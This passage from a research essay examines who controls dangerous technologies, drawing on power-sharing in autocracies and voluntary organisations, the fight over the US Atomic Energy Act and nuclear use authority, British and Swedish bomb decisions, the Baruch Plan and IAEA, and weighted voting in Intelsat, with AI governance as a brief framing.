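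Imperial Russia provides a better test, because hundreds of districts under one government can be compared. In 1864 the Tsar created elected local assemblies that could levy taxes to fund services such as schools and health care. The law fixed the peasants' share of seats in each district, which ranged from under 30 per cent to over half. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) compared that share with how often peasant unrest occurred in each district from 1851 to 1863. Peasants got fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts and most other theories do not. The finding held when they used only the differences in unrest that they could trace to the history of serfdom or to religious divisions, which makes it less likely that something else explains both the unrest and the seats.

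Castañeda Dower and colleagues then tested the reason behind the prediction. If the model is right, frequent unrest should increase benefits most in districts without an assembly, where peasants have only the threat of unrest. Using the spread of rural schools to measure benefits, they found the reverse. They conclude that no existing model fits both results. Officials may simply not have wanted to give seats to the peasants they feared most, which would produce the same pattern of seats without any promise of future benefits.

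### When a ruling few share power among themselves

Most groups that govern dangerous technologies are small, so it also matters whether a few insiders can hold each other to a bargain. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied this problem in dictatorships, where no independent court can enforce a deal and anyone may resort to violence.

Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. He calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his category includes Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964.

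The figures leave out leaders who died naturally, lost an election, made way for an heir or lost a vote in a ruling body, so they do not measure how often a committee peacefully replaces its leader, which is the form of accountability that matters most here. They do show that dictators removed by force are usually removed by colleagues, which is a kind of accountability to other members of the elite.

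Svolik explains that some leaders get free of dangerous insiders because allies are never sure a rebellion will work. A leader can exploit this doubt by taking power gradually, as another illustration, again not Svolik's, shows. The allies hold 60 units of power. A successful rebellion would restore those 60, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. If a rebellion has a 90 per cent chance of success, it is worth 54. A leader who takes 10 units at once leaves the allies with 50, so they rebel. If he takes only 5, they still have 55 and put up with it. But he is now stronger, and a rebellion may have only an 80 per cent chance of success. It is then worth 48, so he can take another 5 and leave them with 50.

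After enough such steps, the allies can no longer threaten the leader. Svolik calls this *established autocracy*, in contrast to *contested autocracy*, where the allies can still check the leader by threatening to rebel. He expects few leaders to get that far, because most will provoke a rebellion on the way. Those who succeed tend to rule for a long time and lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, for example, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein.

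Committees can slow a leader's accumulation of power. A politburo or junta that meets regularly under known rules lets its members see what the leader is doing. If he skips a meeting or appoints someone without consulting them, all of them notice, and each knows that the others have noticed. Regular meetings also prevent needless rebellions, because allies are less likely to mistake an innocent decision for a power grab.

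A committee cannot itself supply the threat that makes a leader share power. Svolik's main example of success is China, where the leading party and government bodies began to meet regularly under formal rules after Deng Xiaoping's reforms of the 1980s. Egorov and Sonin (2024) report that the government has since removed restrictions on the paramount leader's power. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so some power and resources of their own. But allies who can defend their share can use the same power and resources to overthrow the leader. Meng and colleagues therefore expect a dictator to share power only when the other side could punish a refusal and would leave him alone if he agreed, and when sharing would not take more from him than he is willing to lose.

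If the members of a committee that controls a technology can no longer remove or block its chair, the chair in practice has sole authority, however often the committee meets.

### Organisations that begin as democracies

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that a few people would end up controlling even voluntary organisations with elected leaders. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. He chose them because they believed in democracy, and he doubted that any organisation could practise it internally if they could not.

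Michels argued that a party with thousands of members has to delegate, because they cannot all meet to decide everything. They elect officials, who become full-time experts, run the party newspaper, control the money and know the procedures. Most members lack the time or desire to compete with them, and many are grateful that someone else does the work. Officials who came from factory jobs would have to return to them after losing an election, so they try hard to keep their posts. Michels called this tendency toward rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy".

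The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Two permanent parties competed for its offices, and members voted out sitting presidents several times. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, traces this to unusual features of the trade. Printers often worked nights and spent their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not run, where opponents could organise and learn to lead. Local branches were older than the international union and guarded their independence. Printing also paid well, so a defeated president could return to the shop without a disastrous loss of income or status.

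One such union shows that Michels had not found a law, though he may still have been right about most organisations. Lipset, Trow and Coleman chose the printers because they were exceptional. The case is most useful for the conditions it suggests, each of which gave ordinary members some power that the leaders could not take away. This suggests that elections inside an AI company or a scientific association would give members little power if the incumbents controlled every channel through which a rival could reach the voters.

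### What the excluded can withhold or threaten

In these models and cases, people at the top share control widely when others can withhold something they need or credibly threaten them, and the sharing lasts while those others can still punish attempts to reverse it. The English Parliament could withhold money, and the insiders in Svolik's model can remove a leader. This leverage disappears when the powerful find a substitute for what others provide, as Edward I did, which is why some people worry that advanced AI could take away the leverage of workers and soldiers.

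Leverage does not always bring a say in decisions. German workers had plenty of leverage but got insurance and pensions instead. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people may settle for benefits if they expect to keep their leverage, but need a lasting share of control if they expect to lose it. The Russian evidence gives that part of the argument only mixed support.

A binding concession in which the elite gave up a lot would be evidence against the general claim if it went to people who could neither withhold nor threaten anything, and whose votes no faction of the elite wanted. British women's suffrage comes close. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changed attitudes, and say that the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution. They add that it did little to redistribute income from rich to poor, so the elite may have given up little. A similar case in which the elite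 gave up a lot would be much harder to reconcile with the claim.

The claim would also look weaker if sharing regularly survived for decades after the outsiders had lost their leverage, even though the people in charge could gain by ending it. The same is true if a comparison across many disputes found that groups with leverage won a share of control no more often than groups without it. That comparison has to measure leverage before the outcome, as Castañeda Dower and colleagues did with unrest, because almost any group that won a vote will seem in hindsight to have had some way of forcing the people in charge to share control.

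## Who controlled the atomic bomb inside the states that built it

In the autumn of 1945, the scientists and engineers who had built the atomic bomb could withhold work the US government needed, because most of them were free to go home. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes President Truman's warning to Congress that many of the people who kept the plants running were getting ready to leave. Truman wanted a law quickly, but the fight over it lasted ten months. That fight left an extensive public record, so historians know a good deal about how the country chose who would control the technology.

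Before Hiroshima, hardly anyone could contest control of the bomb. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, and by Pry's count only seven members of Congress knew what the project was. They hid its funding in the Army's budget and told colleagues on the appropriations committees not to ask about it. Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, began to look into the project but dropped the inquiry when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to.

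### The War Department's bill

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a secret group of senior officials, scientists and industrialists, to advise on the bomb and on postwar atomic legislation. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the bill. They wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible, and their early draft gave the armed services four of the nine seats on a new commission. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the finished bill on 3 October.

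Under the May-Johnson bill, the commissioners would work part-time, and a full-time administrator and deputy would run daily operations. Military officers could hold both full-time jobs, and opponents expected them to dominate the commission. At a hearing, General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, said yes when Representative Charles Clason asked whether the bill would leave Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations".

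May at first allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and the witnesses were mostly close to the War Department. This infuriated many of the project's scientists, although not all of them opposed the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer among those who found it acceptable. Opponents in Chicago and Oak Ridge particularly disliked the secrecy rules, under which a researcher could go to prison for ten years. In a petition that the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes, they also objected that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the president or anyone else, and that both could use secrecy to hide policies that critics might attack.

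The bill's opponents formed a federation with a small Washington office and one secretary. APS, the American physicists' society, describes their lobbying as unprecedented and gives their slogan as "No secret; no defense; world control!" The demand for world control came to nothing after the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, failed. The League of Women Voters and a large union federation joined the campaign. May conceded a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support after an aide, John Snyder, listed the bill's faults.

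The National WWII Museum gives the scientists much of the credit for this. They had prestige that autumn, and the laboratories needed them. But several congressmen had their own reasons for disliking the bill. Some feared the commission would give atomic secrets to other countries, and others thought it would give the executive too much power over a future industry. It is hard to say whether the scientists would have won without these allies, some of whom wanted more secrecy than the scientists did.

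### McMahon's substitute

The Senate set up a special committee of eleven members, chaired by Brien McMahon of Connecticut. After weeks of hearings, McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. It provided for five full-time commissioners, made no exception for serving officers, and kept the bombs in civilian custody. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, Groves thought its security provisions weak and the military's role too small. He also expected more eminent people to serve if the work was part-time.

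The May-Johnson bill and McMahon's bill both handed atomic energy to a commission. McMahon presented the choice between them as one between civilian and military control, as popular accounts still do, but supporters of May-Johnson could fairly call their bill civilian too. The bills differed at least as much in how far elected politicians would supervise the commission. Royall and Marbury had wanted to limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners, and Groves admitted that their bill, May-Johnson, left Congress with little control beyond the budget. McMahon's bill, in its final form, gave the president and Congress much more say.

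After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, conservative members toughened McMahon's bill. A section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, notes that a promise to share basic science freely had disappeared by August. The final penalties included death for passing secrets with intent to injure the United States, harsher than anything the scientists had campaigned against the previous autumn.

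The armed services also regained some influence. The Vandenberg amendment created a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commission. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946. On 20 July the House passed its own version by 265 votes to 79, which included a seat on the commission for a military representative. Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept that seat and that the House backed down. Truman signed the Act on 1 August. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for complete civilian control, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

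The result fits Moe's theory of agency design quite well. The armed services lost the main argument, but they still had allies in Congress and gained a formal way to interfere with an agency they had not wanted.

### Who could stop the Commission

The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission and three bodies to advise or watch it.

| Body | Members and who chose them | What it could stop | Who could remove members |
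|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five, chosen by the president with the Senate's consent | Private production of bomb material, and any use of atomic energy that needed a licence | The president, for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians, chosen by the president | Nothing | The Act names nobody |
| Military Liaison Committee | Any number of representatives, chosen by the Secretaries of War and the Navy | Nothing directly, but either secretary could take its objection to the president, whose decision was final | In practice, the two secretaries |
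| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives, chosen by the presiding officers of the two houses | Bills on atomic energy, all of which went to it first | Voters, at the next election |

Each member of the Atomic Energy Commission had one vote, and three members made a quorum. The Commission reported to Congress every January and July. At least once a year, the president decided how much bomb material the Commission should produce, and it could make bombs only if he expressly consented each year. Pry argues that the Atomic Energy Act put Congress in charge of atomic energy, but the president made the final decision on at least the number of bombs. The Commission had more freedom over civilian uses, although it had to give Congress ninety days to forbid a new use before licensing it.

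Elected politicians had more control over this commission than over the Federal Open Market Committee. The commission depended on Congress for money, and the terms of all the first commissioners ended two years after the Act became law, which gave the president and the Senate an early chance to replace the whole board. The public had less control than the politicians, because although voters could dismiss members of the Joint Committee, the Act's secrecy rules kept voters from learning much of what those members knew.

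### An overseer that wanted more bombs

The Commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and the Committee could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts. Unlike other joint committees of modern times, it could also send bills to both houses. It later acquired a *legislative veto*, which let it block some executive decisions before they took effect. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

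By Bovens's definition the Joint Committee was a formidable forum, but whichever party controlled it, it mostly pressed for more nuclear material and a larger arsenal. The clearest example is the hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the government's chosen experts on the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered a crash programme to build one. Every member present opposed it, and so did most of the commissioners, but their objections were not binding. McMahon lobbied hard for the weapon, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

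Critics came to see the Joint Committee as a promoter of the programme it was supposed to oversee. Secrecy made this more likely because few outsiders had the clearance to contradict its members. People who wanted more bombs or reactors also had good reason to court those members. The Commission had a similar conflict because it both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s, more critics argued that its rules on radiation and other hazards were too lax.

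Congress abolished the Commission with effect from 1975, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. It then moved most of the Joint Committee's work on civilian nuclear power to other committees, and closed the Joint Committee in August 1977. Although it took nearly thirty years, an elected legislature had shut down two powerful bodies, partly because of how they had behaved. This is evidence against the claim that such bodies escape punishment.

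### The order to use the bomb

The Act did not decide who could order a nuclear attack. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) describes how that question stayed open until 1948, even though Congress thought it had already settled who controlled atomic energy.

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an article on The President and the Bomb, a research website to which Wellerstein contributes, Stimson approved the strike order, and Groves later called the president's part "one of noninterference". The United States had promised Britain in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 not to use the bomb against anyone else without British consent. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that the United States could drop another bomb on Japan in about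 a week. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to hand weapons over to the military for any use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". *The President and the Bomb* points out that this clause covers custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons, and leaves open who may order their use. In practice, the Commission's custody was enough to control use for a while, because the military had no bombs of its own to drop.

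As relations with the Soviet Union worsened in early 1948, the armed services tried seriously to get custody of the bomb. In May, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall, a lawyer who had helped draft the May-Johnson bill, asked the National Security Council who could authorise an attack. He suggested that it might be the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, acting on their own initiative, or the president, or "some other agent of the Government". *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, in The President and the Bomb, quotes a State Department official who assumed that the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs would make the decision, so control by a committee was a real possibility.

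The two sides met Truman on 21 July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to the notes of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, in National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the people who would use a weapon needed to handle it and that split control could cause fatal delay. Lilienthal replied that the bomb raised questions of national policy that only the president could weigh. Royall complained that spending 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them. National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a diary record of the meeting, reports Truman's answer that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he meant to keep it. Two days later he told his cabinet that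 the military would not get custody.

In September the National Security Council's paper NSC-30 put this in writing, leaving the decision to use atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". NSC-30 also advised against raising the question in public, warning that any debate might make Soviet leaders doubt American resolve. It said that if the American people were to decide at all, they should do so in an actual emergency, when there would have been little time to ask them.

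Presidential control of the bomb never gained a firmer legal basis under Truman. In November 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use, but no such law existed. Under Eisenhower the military gained custody of most of the arsenal. Some commanders also received advance permission to use weapons in certain circumstances, but their authority still came from the president.

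In the United States, the most important decision about nuclear weapons, whether to use them, belongs to the president alone rather than to a committee or coalition. The president is elected and can consult anyone, but nobody else has to agree, and voters could judge the decision only after the attack. The political scientist Robert Dahl later made nuclear weapons his leading example of decisions that had escaped democratic control. In the Soviet Union, the authority lay with the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, so the technology itself did not require one person to decide. The American arrangement came largely from President Truman's distrust of his generals.

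### Six ministers in London

Britain had helped to build the bomb and expected to keep sharing in the work. The Act of 1946 ended that by barring the Commission from giving other countries the information, which pushed Britain towards building its own bomb. The senators who wrote the Act had never seen the secret Quebec Agreement, and McMahon later told Winston Churchill that there would have been no such Act if they had.

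Parliament passed Britain's Atomic Energy Act in November 1946, giving control of atomic energy to a single minister, the Minister of Supply. The Act did not mention a decision to make weapons because ministers had not yet made one. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, put that question to GEN 163, a cabinet committee of six ministers including himself, and they decided to build a bomb. Attlee had left out the two ministers in charge of economic policy, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who had objected to the cost of an earlier part of the programme. He did not consult the full cabinet either, and later said he thought some of his colleagues could not keep such a secret.

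Parliament found out on 12 May 1948, sixteen months later. Asked about progress on modern weapons, the defence minister replied that all types were under development, "including atomic weapons", and declined to say more.

GEN 163 is an almost perfect example of control by a committee. Most of its members had won seats in Parliament, but Attlee alone chose them for this decision. The House of Commons could in theory have brought the government down over the bomb, but only once it knew about the decision, and it showed little interest when it found out. Labour lost power in 1951 for other reasons, and Churchill's government tested the bomb the next year. The case is weaker evidence about contested control, however, because only other ministers could have contested the decision at the time, and Attlee avoided a contest by not inviting the likely objectors.

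### Sweden's open argument

Sweden is a useful comparison because it came close to building a bomb but never did. Its defence researchers began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the head of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly argued that the country needed them. The governing Social Democrats split over the question. The party's women's federation led the opposition and Foreign Minister Östen Undén sided with it, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards building the bomb.

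Swedes argued in newspapers, at party meetings and in parliament about whether to build an atomic bomb. In 1958 the government refused to fund research on designing a weapon but allowed research on protecting the country against one. A committee of the governing party then recommended postponing the main decision, and the party kept postponing it as support for a bomb fell. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits it not to acquire nuclear weapons.

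In Sweden, elected politicians made the final decision and rejected the bomb against the advice of the country's most senior officer. That counts against the expectation that insiders prevail, but two things weaken the case. First, research on protection against nuclear weapons overlapped heavily with research on making them, and in 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that weapons-related work had continued until 1972, well beyond what most voters thought they had agreed to. Second, it is unclear how much the debate affected the decision. A bomb would have taken money from conventional forces, which made some officers less enthusiastic, and many Swedish planners expected American help in a war, so a small committee with the same facts might also have given up the bomb.

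### How much secrecy explains

Case histories like these can show how a country came to choose one arrangement over another. Minutes, diaries and rejected drafts show that Congress considered a more independent commission, and that American officials considered giving the Joint Chiefs authority over the bomb's use. But three countries are too few to show how often committees win, and these three have attracted attention partly because their records are good. The outcomes are also hard to classify. Even within the United States, one could count the result as a commission under political supervision or a president with sole authority, depending on which decision one thinks the parties were fighting over.

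Wartime secrecy is a rival explanation for much of what happened. A project that had to stay hidden from Germany could have only a few people in charge, and they were well placed to write the first rules for peacetime. The timing supports this. Only seven members of Congress knew about the bomb while it was secret, but within a year of Hiroshima Congress had held open hearings, rejected the War Department's bill and set up a standing committee of eighteen. In Britain six ministers made the decision in secret, while Sweden debated the bomb openly and its politicians rejected it. On this view secrecy, rather than a contest over control, puts a small committee in charge, and the contest over the American law if anything brought more people in.

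But leaders also chose secrecy. The war was over when Attlee picked his six ministers, and part of the attraction of a small secret meeting was that it excluded Dalton and Cripps. NSC-30 gave a reason for avoiding public debate that the Soviet threat made plausible, but its advice also spared the government an argument it might have lost. Where leaders keep a secret partly to keep control, secrecy can't be a separate explanation for why so few people had a say. Cases where the technology was public knowledge from the start would separate the effect of secrecy from that of the desire for control better than the bomb does.

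## International settlements: atomic energy, satellites and the deep seabed

Communications satellites and deep-seabed minerals were public knowledge from the start, and governments argued over both at conferences that left long records. They argued over atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, after the bomb's existence had become public. In all three disputes, the United States had most of the technology and other governments wanted a say in its use.

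These disputes can show how equally governments share control, but they can't show much about whether democratic bodies win, because the world has no electorate to choose one. Many international organisations give each member state one vote. People often call this democratic, even though governments choose the delegates and Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. Equal votes do protect weak states from strong ones. The question here is whether strong states accept them once something valuable is at stake.

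### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The US government did not yet have a position, so the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to produce one. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the five, supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March.

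The consultants decided that inspection alone would not work. The same reactor can make electricity and plutonium, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended, in plants that other people ran and understood better. The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes this and similar plans of the period, under which countries would surrender the technology to an organisation that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Countries could still do safer work themselves, such as medical research with radioactive tracers.

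Ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who mined it would be breaking the agreement, whatever reason they gave. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government could seize the plants on its own soil, but other countries would have similar ones, and it would need perhaps a year to make bombs. That delay was meant to give everyone else time to react. The consultants said little about who would govern the Authority or how its members would vote, although it would have been one of the most powerful organisations ever created.

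### Baruch and the veto

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the UN commission. Baruch was less keen than the consultants on having the Authority own the mines, and he cared much more about punishing violators. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto Security Council action. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed that they give up the veto when a country had broken the atomic agreement.

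Acheson and Lilienthal thought this clause did no good. If a great power started building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a different voting rule would not make that decision any easier. Acheson also expected the Soviet government to see the clause as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance against it.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered that governments should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls, with the veto intact. Each plan required the other side to go first. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, with only the Americans' word that they would hand them over at a later stage. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed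 their bombs with no way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building any. This is the same commitment problem that makes a ruler's promises hard to believe, but here it applied to both sides.

The Soviet government valued its veto because most members of the United Nations usually sided with the United States. In December the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no country could veto the inspectors' daily work, but he would not give up the veto over punishment, and Baruch would not drop the clause removing it. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

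The talks broke down over the veto, but they might well have failed without that dispute. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Among the scholars Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and so rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Because Baruch did not give way on the veto, historians do not know whether the Soviet government would have accepted other terms.

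### An agency and a club of suppliers

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, has a much smaller job than the Authority would have had. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that countries which have promised not to make bombs are not diverting material. It owns no uranium mines or power stations.

Every member state has one vote in the Agency's General Conference, which meets once a year, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Each year the outgoing Board designates members for the next one. It chooses the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading country in any region that those ten leave out. This usually fills 13 seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The same leading countries return year after year, so the United States has never had to win an election to sit on the Board.

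Each governor has one vote and nobody has a veto. The 13 designated members could not carry a decision alone, though they could block the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority. They seldom vote as a group, since the United States, Russia and China are all among them. The strongest step the Board can take is to report a country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3. The five permanent members still have their vetoes there, so the Soviet position prevailed on the point that mattered most to Baruch.

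In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on which nuclear exports to refuse and what conditions to place on the rest. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 members by 2013. The Group is a coalition with no treaty, and each government applies the common guidelines through its own export licences. Non-members that buy nuclear technology have no vote on the conditions.

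The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so every member formally has a veto. In 2008 the United States asked the Group to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the Group's creation. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out at first and won some changes to the wording, but gave way under heavy pressure. They could legally have blocked the exemption, but doing so against Washington's wishes would have harmed their own interests.

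A supplier also has a good reason to want the other suppliers to join. If one exporter refuses a sale and another makes it, the first loses the business and the buyer still gets the reactor. That explains why the Group brought in the Soviet Union in the middle of the Cold War. It also fits the point that Riker's minimal coalitions make little sense when an outsider can defeat the members' purpose.

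### Why the United States wanted partners in orbit

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company meant to build a global satellite system with other countries. The telephone and telegraph companies chose six of its fifteen directors, public shareholders chose six and the president appointed three.

The United States could probably have built the system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed up. But the government was losing the space race and wanted a quick success that would impress poorer countries, and a system imposed by Washington would have impressed them less. If the government had left the system to AT&T, which dominated American telephony, the company would probably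 have served the profitable traffic between the United States and Europe and ignored most of the world.

The system also needed foreign cooperation for practical reasons. A satellite is little use without ground stations in other countries, and foreign governments had to build those or let Americans do it. The system also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated on a one-country, one-vote basis.

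American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because they expected poorer countries to insist on one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would stall. The Europeans thought about threatening to build a rival system but had neither the rockets nor the satellites. Instead, they negotiated together and refused COMSAT's request for separate talks. The United States then insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan, partly as a counterweight.

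Both sides thought American leverage would shrink. A February 1964 position paper in the US Department of State's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years" because nobody else could launch the satellites. It predicted that the Europeans would let COMSAT run things at first if they got assurances about the permanent organisation. Governments struck roughly that bargain in August 1964, when they signed an interim agreement that created Intelsat and promised a conference on permanent arrangements, with 1970 as the target date.

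The Soviet Union did not join. At talks in Geneva that June, its delegates objected that the plan based American majority control on telephone traffic and gave little weight to television. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

### How the 1964 votes worked

An Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed the system, and its members had votes in proportion to their share of the costs. According to the American papers in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, negotiators had based those shares mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. Long domestic calls counted, so traffic to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the United States' share.

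The annex to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives COMSAT, which cast the American votes, a 61.0 per cent share. Forethought gives 60.1, but the annex must be right, because its figures add up to 100. Founders' shares would fall as other countries joined, but the newcomers together could never have more than 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. If it had started at 60.1, it could have fallen to just below half.

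Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts and launches, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 more. If the members still disagreed after sixty days, some of these decisions, mostly about building the first global system, needed only 8.5 beyond the American votes.

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power under rules like these. The *Banzhaf index*, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in 1965, measures how often a member's vote is decisive. The calculation covers every combination of members that could carry a decision. A member is decisive in a combination if the others in it would lose without that member. Each member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

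Suppose the committee had three blocs: the United States with 61.0 votes, Canada, Australia and Japan with 8.5, and the Europeans with 30.5.

- On ordinary decisions the United States can win alone or with any partner. It is decisive in all four winning combinations, and nobody else is decisive in any.
- Important decisions need 73.5 votes. The United States and Europe can reach that together, with or without the third bloc, but the United States and the third bloc have only 69.5. The United States and Europe are each decisive twice.
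- After sixty days the threshold is 69.5, so either partner will do. The United States is decisive in all three winning combinations. Each of the others is decisive once, when it is the only partner.

| Decision | United States | Canada, Australia and Japan | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Some important decisions after 60 days | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

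On the most important matters, the Europeans formally had as much power as the United States despite holding under a third of the votes, though in some cases only for two months. After that, the United States could turn to the smaller bloc, which had exactly the 8.5 votes it needed. Britain, with 8.4, could not provide them alone.

### What the index leaves out

The result for important decisions depends on the Europeans voting together. If Britain votes separately, the United States still has an index of a half, but the remaining Europeans fall to three tenths. Britain gets one tenth. Canada, Australia and Japan, who previously had nothing, together get another tenth, because they and Britain could now give the Americans enough votes. The Europeans therefore had good reason to be so stubborn about negotiating as a group.

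New members would also have changed whose votes the United States needed. Once they had their full 17 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would have dropped to about 7.1 per cent, too little to help the United States even after sixty days. If the new members had all voted together, they could have supplied the 12.5 extra votes, and the Americans would no longer have needed the Europeans. But that would have required agreement among a large number of countries with little else in common.

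Even for ordinary decisions, an index of 1 slightly overstates the United States' control. The committee could not meet unless members other than the largest one attended with at least 8.5 votes between them, so a general boycott would have stopped its work. But the index also leaves out the influence the United States had through COMSAT's position as manager. COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose most of the contractors, so it could shape proposals before members voted.

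Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. Members were supposed to aim for unanimity under the agreement, and they may have agreed on most things because everyone wanted a system that worked. But members have little reason to force a vote they know they would lose, so most decisions would also be unanimous if the weaker members usually gave way. Minutes showing which proposals COMSAT changed or withdrew after objections would help distinguish these explanations in a way that a list of votes would not.

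### The renegotiation

The interim arrangement was to stay in force until a permanent one replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority by stalling. The talks ran three years past the target, but the agreement that took effect in February 1973 was much less favourable to the Americans than the interim one.

It was also less favourable than their opening offer. In October 1967 the United States had proposed capping any member's votes in the governing body at 50 per cent, with decisions there needing two thirds of the votes. Decisions in a new assembly would have needed the support of members holding two thirds of the investment. Any member with more than a third of both the votes and the investment could therefore have blocked decisions in both bodies.

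The final text, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), capped any member's share of the vote at 40 per cent. A Board of about twenty governors could decide by two thirds of the weighted votes, so a member with 40 per cent could block a decision taken this way. But a decision also passed if all but three governors agreed, however few weighted votes they had. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to block a decision. COMSAT also had to give up managing the system by 1979.

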